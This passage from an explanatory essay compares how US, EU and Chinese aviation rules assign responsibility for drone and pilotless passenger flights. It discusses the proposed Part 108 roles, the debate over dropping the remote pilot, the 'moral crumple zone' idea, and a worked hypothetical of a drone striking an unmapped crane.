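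The airline has to train its staff, maintain its aircraft and control which flights start, continue or end. On international flights, it must also pay proven damages for a passenger's death or injury, up to about $200,000, even if nobody was at fault. It can avoid paying more than that by proving it was not negligent. A passenger's family therefore does not have to establish whether the captain, the dispatcher or the autopilot caused the accident.

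### The remote pilot in US and EU rules

Part 107, the main US rule for small drones since August 2016, puts most of these duties on the remote pilot in command. This person must be named for every flight, hold an FAA certificate and have final authority over the flight. Before takeoff, the remote pilot must check the weather, the airspace, the people nearby and any hazards on the ground. The remote pilot must also make sure that the drone would not pose an undue hazard if it went out of control for any reason.

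The Flight Safety Foundation noted that the remote pilot certificate closely resembles an airline pilot's, which it said reinforces the holder's responsibility and authority. But applicants take only a knowledge test, with no test of flying skill. Manufacturers have few duties under Part 107, because most drones flown under it need no airworthiness certificate. The remote pilot has to judge whether the drone is fit to fly.

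EU rules divide duties between the operator and the remote pilot. For flights that need a specific operations risk assessment (SORA), the operator writes the procedures, makes sure its staff are competent and designates a remote pilot for each flight. The remote pilot must avoid crewed aircraft and break off any flight that endangers people or property.

The EU definition of a remote pilot includes someone who only monitors an automatic flight, as long as they can intervene and change its course at any time. If nobody can intervene, the flight counts as autonomous, and the operator must allocate the remote pilot's duties through its own procedures. EU law therefore provides for flights without a remote pilot, but leaves the operator and the authority to work out who is responsible for each duty.

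### The roles proposed in Part 108

Part 108, which is still a proposal, would replace the remote pilot with two positions and give companies more duties. The FAA calls this a "corporate responsibility model" in its explanation of the rule, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025).

| Party | Main duties under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Operator, usually a company | Get approval for the area, identify and reduce hazards, train staff, keep records, report failures |
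| Operations supervisor | Answer for the safety and security of the whole operation |
| Flight coordinator | Oversee individual drones and intervene if necessary |
| Manufacturer | Show that the design meets accepted standards, test and inspect each drone, publish its limits, collect flight data |
| Data service provider | Get FAA approval, meet industry standards, keep test data and a record of software changes |

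Neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator would need a pilot certificate. The operations supervisor would be "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of every drone, wording very close to the rule for airline captains. A captain commands one aircraft, but a delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. If each drone made 30 flights a day, one operations supervisor would have final authority over 3,000 flights a day without watching any of them.

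Sources disagree on whether the proposal requires a coordinator for every flight. The FAA fact sheet lists a coordinator as a requirement for operators with a certificate, and the crop-spraying association NAAA understood that operators with a permit would need one too. But according to DroneXL, an operator needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If DroneXL is right, a manufacturer could decide, with the FAA's approval, that nobody needs to watch its drone.

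The manufacturer would also set the number of drones per coordinator in its manual, since it should know better than its customers how often the drone needs help. But a higher number makes the drone cheaper to operate and easier to sell, so the FAA would need to check the evidence behind it.

A drone operator could act as its own data service provider under the companion rule, Part 146. The operator would then clearly be responsible for any mistake in the data, but no second company would be checking for one.

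### Pilotless passenger flights in China

In China, a national regulation in force since January 2024 gives whoever organises an unmanned flight primary responsibility for its safety. Commercial operators must have liability insurance. For aircraft as large as the EH216-S passenger aircraft, the operator needs a certificate and the people who control the aircraft need a licence. CCAR-92, the CAAC's operating rules for unmanned aircraft, sets out the conditions for these approvals.

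Responsibility for the EH216-S centres on the companies that hold its two operator certificates. Under China's Civil Code, the operator of a civil aircraft is liable for harm to others unless the victim caused it deliberately. A bystander injured by the aircraft would not have to prove that the software was defective or that a controller had been careless.

It is less clear who inside the company would be held responsible for a bad decision. A controller's licence suits someone who steers an aircraft, but the EH216-S flies itself along a preset route. The person in the ground centre may have legal duties but only a few commands for carrying them out.

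The manufacturer, EHang, also had a stake in both operators when they received their certificates. The Guangzhou operator was a wholly owned subsidiary and the Hefei operator was a joint venture. Information about faults can reach the designers quickly in such a group, and the companies have less reason to blame each other after an accident. But a subsidiary is much less likely than an independent airline to refuse to fly an aircraft it distrusts.

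### What a pilotless air taxi would need in the United States and the EU

Part 108 excludes passenger flights, so the four-seat air taxi would come under ordinary US passenger rules. These require a certificated pilot in command and assume that this person is in the cockpit. The FAA would have to change those rules or grant exemptions from them, and settle several questions:

- Can someone on the ground be the pilot in command, and what licence would that person need?
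- Can one person be the pilot in command of three air taxis at once, as Wisk's plans might require?
- Who has the duty to see and avoid other aircraft when nobody is looking out of a window?
- Who has authority over the passengers when there is no crew on board?

The second question is the hardest for Wisk's business. A captain's final authority is based on the captain being able to give one aircraft full attention in an emergency. A supervisor of three air taxis who was handling an emergency on one would keep legal authority over the other two, unless the rules provided for a handover to a colleague.

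In the EU, the air taxi would fall into the certified category, which allows for licensed remote pilots. But the operating rules the EU adopted for air taxis in 2024 cover only aircraft with a pilot on board. EASA would have to draft equivalent rules for pilotless flights, including rules for training and licensing the people on the ground. It would also have to decide whether people who can only choose from a list of commands count as remote pilots.

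The rules on liability to passengers would need the least change. EU law already applies the international compensation rules to domestic flights by EU airlines, and those rules require the carrier to pay whether a person or an automated system was flying.

### The dispute over dropping the remote pilot

Pilots' groups and some drone companies want Part 108 to keep the remote pilot. Their argument has three premises:

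1. People on the ground still do much of a pilot's work.
2. A certificate is the right way to make sure they are competent.
3. A certificate holder is personally accountable.

The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 American unions, argues in its letter *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial Drones* (2025) that many traditional pilot duties, such as avoiding other aircraft and dealing with air traffic controllers, remain with the remote operator at least in some capacity. This is true of someone who steers a drone around a bridge to inspect it, but much less true of the Wing pilots in the simulator study, whose main decision was whether to pause deliveries.

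The objectors have found a gap in the rules on competence. DroneXL (2025) reports that Pilot Institute, which sells courses to remote pilots, compared coordinators with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training at an approved school. Coordinators would need five hours of experience with the model they work with, plus whatever training their employer chose to give. Pilot Institute's warning that employers could design minimal courses is plausible, even though the company profits from training. The unions say that airline pilots need at least 25 hours of supervised experience on passenger or cargo flights.

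The Part 107 certificate would not fill this gap, because a knowledge test cannot show that someone can manage 20 drones in a storm. Certificates are also not the only solution. The FAA notes in its dispatching proposal that staff who monitor charter flights need only their airline's authorisation, although those flights have a certificated captain on board.

The drone company DroneUp supports most of Part 108 but "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It wants coordinators to have at least the kind of training required of staff who monitor helicopter ambulance flights. Those staff don't need an FAA certificate, but they must complete 80 hours of approved training and pass approved tests. A similar requirement would address most of the objection about coordinators' competence, even without a remote pilot.

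Personal accountability is harder to replace. The FAA can suspend a certificate, which stops its holder from doing the same job for any employer. A coordinator fired by one company for ignoring alerts could start at another the next day, because the proposed government background check screens for security risks, not incompetence. A certificate also gives its holder a good reason to refuse an unsafe order. But people who fear losing a certificate may hide mistakes that their company could have learned from.

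The case for making the organisation responsible also has three premises:

1. Automation now does most of the work that keeps a drone safe.
2. The organisation controls the design, training and procedures.
3. A regulator can hold the organisation to account for them.

The FAA argues that automation has shrunk the pilot's role and will continue to do so. This describes a large delivery fleet well but a two-person survey company poorly. The proposal would also end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, so small companies could not simply continue under the old rule. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), commenters warned that the FAA's approach would ground operations that depend on skilled pilots with direct control. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep the remote pilot in command for simple, low-risk flights. That is a reasonable compromise, since the FAA's argument about automation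 holds for only some operators.

Organisations control most of what matters for safety. For example, a software update caused Amazon's two crashes in Oregon, and a better-qualified person monitoring the flights could not have prevented them. But at least two companies are usually involved. An operator that buys its drones chooses the routes and staff, while the manufacturer controls the software. If only the operator were responsible, the duty would fall on a company that may be unable to inspect the code.

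A regulator can hold a company to account only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose checking every route for new cranes costs a company $200,000 a year, and skipping the checks causes one crash every 20 years that costs it $2 million. The expected cost of skipping them is $100,000 a year, so a company that considers only money will skip them. If the FAA would also suspend the company's permit after such a crash, costing it another $4 million, the expected cost rises to $300,000 a year and the checks are worth paying for. The threat of suspension works only if the FAA has enough inspectors to discover that the company skipped the checks, and if the company expects to survive long enough to suffer the penalty.

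A company and an individual can both be responsible, as in an airline. The training company Drone U's *Part 108* recommends authorising organisations instead of certifying each pilot, but also calls for set credentials for each role and a manual override for when the automation malfunctions. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, wants a higher standard of accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. It would probably be best to make the company answer for the whole system and require a standard test for anyone with the power to stop a flight.

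### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a named person responsible could also be less fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

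One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, whose crew suddenly had to take over after the speed probes became blocked. Another is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system commanded the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Accounts that focus on the operators' mistakes can leave out how the design made those mistakes likely.

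A more recent case fits the idea only partly. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety management, including its poor supervision of drivers, so one person took the criminal blame for a failure that had several causes. But the investigators also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so the driver had some control over the outcome.

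Part 108 could put coordinators in a similar position. Pilot Institute objected that coordinators could work 14-hour days with no separate limit on the time they spend overseeing flights. A company could give a tired coordinator too many drones and then blame the coordinator for failing to answer an alert.

Glider pilots without transmitters would often have to give way to drones, so they could also be legally at fault if they collided with one that was almost impossible to see. In its comments to the FAA, AOPA (2025) cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots had well under a 10% chance of seeing a small hobby-type drone.

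Supporters of holding a named person responsible reply that removing that person does not shift the blame to the right place. In a large company, each department may have made only a small mistake, and nobody may feel responsible for the result. A named person gives the regulator someone to question and colleagues someone to warn, and has a strong personal reason to stop an unsafe flight.

The reply is sound for decisions that the person really controls and has enough information and time to make. An operations supervisor can take a day to approve a route and can refuse to launch without a current obstacle map. It is fair to hold the supervisor accountable for that map, provided the company supplies the money and staff to check it. A coordinator with only a few seconds to respond should answer for ignoring alerts or leaving the desk, but not for being slower than a computer.

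### A crane missing from the map

Suppose the parcel drone is carrying its operator's own spare parts over a suburb, beyond line of sight, when it encounters a new crane. The builder had reported the crane, but the company that supplies the obstacle map left it out. The drone's camera also fails to recognise the crane's thin steel arm.

When the drone is 200 m from the crane, the data service corrects its map and sends an alert to a coordinator who is watching 20 drones. The drone's software uses map corrections only before takeoff, so the drone keeps flying toward the crane at 25 m/s and will hit it in eight seconds. The drone needs 78 m to stop, so the coordinator has 4.9 seconds to order it to stop. The coordinator is dealing with another drone and opens the alert after nine seconds, when the drone has already hit the crane. A falling piece of the drone injures a pedestrian.

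The table sets out the parties' duties. The Part 107 column assumes that the company has a waiver for such flights.

| Party | Part 107 | Part 108 proposal | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching | Remote pilot in command, who must check for ground hazards and has final authority | Flight coordinator, who must intervene if necessary | Remote pilot, who must break off a dangerous flight |
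| Operator | Must keep to the conditions of its waiver | Must identify and reduce hazards, with an operations supervisor answerable for overall safety | Must provide sound procedures and competent staff |
| Manufacturer | Generally needs no FAA approval of the design | Must meet accepted standards and state the drone's limits | Must support the safety claims, with an EASA check at higher assurance levels |
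| Data service | Has no general duty under Part 107 | Needs FAA approval if Part 146 covers its service | Needs a certificate for some services in designated drone airspace |
| Unsettled | Whether a commercial map was a sufficient check | Whether Part 146 covers crane data, and whether 20 drones were too many | Whether someone with 20 drones counts as able to intervene |

Under Part 107, the remote pilot is the most likely to be held responsible. The FAA could argue that the pilot, who has final authority, should have checked the map against another source, such as a recent site visit. The pilot could reply that nobody can visit every building site under 20 routes each morning. That reply would be much stronger if the FAA had accepted the map when it granted the waiver.

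The Part 108 proposal would move the main duty to the operator. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage. If the manufacturer's manual allows 20 and the operator assigns 20 on a route with a lot of building work, the FAA could still say that was too many. The proposal does not make clear whether following the manual would be a complete defence.

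The data service's duties are also uncertain, because the services described in the proposal mainly keep aircraft apart. Pilot Institute objected that the collision-avoidance requirements do not cover ground hazards such as cranes. The operator would still have to report any failure of an automated data service, and the accident itself if it caused more than $500 in damage. The FAA could use these reports to find the faulty map before another operator relied on it.

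In the EU, responsibility depends largely on whether the person watching counted as a remote pilot. That person could have stopped the drone, but was unlikely to do so in time with 20 drones to watch and 4.9 seconds to respond. If an authority decided that the flight was autonomous, it would ask how the operator had allocated the duty to avoid obstacles. The certified services in EU drone airspace provide information on airspace restrictions and traffic, and a crane might not appear in either.

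In the United States, the injured pedestrian's claim for compensation would be handled separately, probably in a state court, which could divide the cost between the operator, the manufacturer and the data company. In the 1980s, American appeals courts treated printed navigation charts as products, so a publisher could be liable for an error without proof of carelessness. It is not settled whether the same rule applies to an obstacle map that changes by the minute.

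The EU's new product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. They can also cover a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. If the manufacturer had built this map service into the drone or approved its use, the pedestrian could have a claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The rules exclude damage to property used only for business, so the crane's owner would have to rely on national law.
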